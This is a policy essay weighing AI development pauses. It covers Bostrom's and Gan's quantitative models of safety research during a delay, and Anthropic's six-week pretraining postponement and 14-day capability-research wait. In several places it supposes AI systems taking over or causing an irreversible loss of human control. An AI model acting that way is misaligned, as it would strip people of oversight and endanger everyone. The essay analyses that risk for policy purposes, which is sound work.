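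Supporters of faster AI add that a delay might only prolong human control before AI takes over anyway. A delay might change the long-term outcome if researchers used the time to give AI systems better goals and the systems then kept those goals, as in MacAskill's account of lock-in. The delay changes only the date if the systems would have had the same goals without the extra research.

### When nobody knows how fast safety improves

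Bostrom's formula needs a value for r, the rate at which research reduces the risk from AI, but nobody has measured it. Supporters of speed suspect that the risk would fall slowly during a pause. They point out that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is good evidence about failures that people survive, but an irreversible loss of control would leave nobody able to fix the next version. Bostrom's late pause partly answers the supporters' objection, because researchers would test the actual system before releasing it.

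Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the leading company. In Gan's scenario, the hazard of running the final model without any safety knowledge is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

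Eighteen months of development plus a year's delay gives 30 months in total. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 57 per cent, as productive as Gan assumes. Below that level, no pause or speed limit will work because nobody can produce the knowledge in time, so the regulator has to accept either more risk or a longer delay. If safety research might achieve almost nothing, the regulator cannot guarantee the risk ceiling with any fixed deadline.

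The 57 per cent is a minimum, since it leaves no computing power for building the AI. Gan therefore tests a plan that a company could carry out. The company does only safety research for a year, then repeats its original development path with an eighth of its computing power while the rest stays on safety. This plan keeps both promises if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and so lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, a company could keep both promises with 7.5 months of initial safety work, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent.

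A regulator could instead fix how companies divide their computing power. The dates would then be predictable, but the risk would depend on how well the research went. Gan's ceiling, by contrast, fixes the risk and lets the delay vary.

These results depend on a model that leaves out rivals' reactions, assumes the company obeys, and treats the danger as over once AI surpasses the best experts. They also depend on early knowledge carrying over to later AI models. If half of it is lost, the plan works only if safety research is more productive than Gan assumes. But the central point holds even without these simplifications, because a fixed year of delay can still be ample or useless depending on a quantity that nobody knows.

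### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried a small delay. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up, and that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

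The delay is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that include alignment.

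The delay to dangerous capabilities is much shorter than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic has delayed one training run, but its other research continues.

A small reduction in risk would justify a delay of two or three days. About 425,000 people die in two and a half days, or roughly one in 19,000 of those now alive. Even if AI would have saved all of them, the delay breaks even for people alive today if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.005 percentage points. If that risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, two and a half days of ordinary safety progress lowers it by about 0.014 points. In Gan's more alarming scenario, the reduction is about a quarter of a point.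 All of this assumes that safety work continues at full speed while development of dangerous capabilities is paused.

The change in staffing could matter more than the days gained. Suppose it made the risk fall by 11 per cent instead of 10 over the next year. A risk of 20 per cent would then fall to 17.8 per cent instead of 18. That extra reduction of 0.2 percentage points is about 14 times the reduction from two and a half days of ordinary progress. This benefit does not depend on the delay, and it would continue for as long as those employees stayed in their new jobs.

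For security, the full six weeks may count. A thief cannot steal a model's weights before the company has trained it, so a delay helps most when it lets the company finish its new defences first. A six-week delay does this if the defences would otherwise have been ready five weeks after the model. If they would have been six months late, the model will still be poorly protected for most of that time, and the delay will have achieved much less.

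Outsiders can't easily tell which of these is happening. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the announcement changed neither the date nor the gap. Another commenter thought the announcement was more than a delay, because moving researchers to safety work is costly for the company.

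Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

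Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time safety needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown. By Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown of many years would probably need an international agreement. If Lifland is right, six weeks can improve the odds slightly but is not enough time to make the risks very small.

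The value of the delay also depends heavily on what Anthropic does in January. If it starts training on schedule regardless of the state of its security and alignment, the delay helps only as much as the work completed in that time. If it waits until both meet the higher standard, the protections will be in place before the model, however long they take. Amodei's phrase "at least six weeks" allows for a longer wait, but Anthropic's American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind, so a longer wait would put it at a serious competitive disadvantage.
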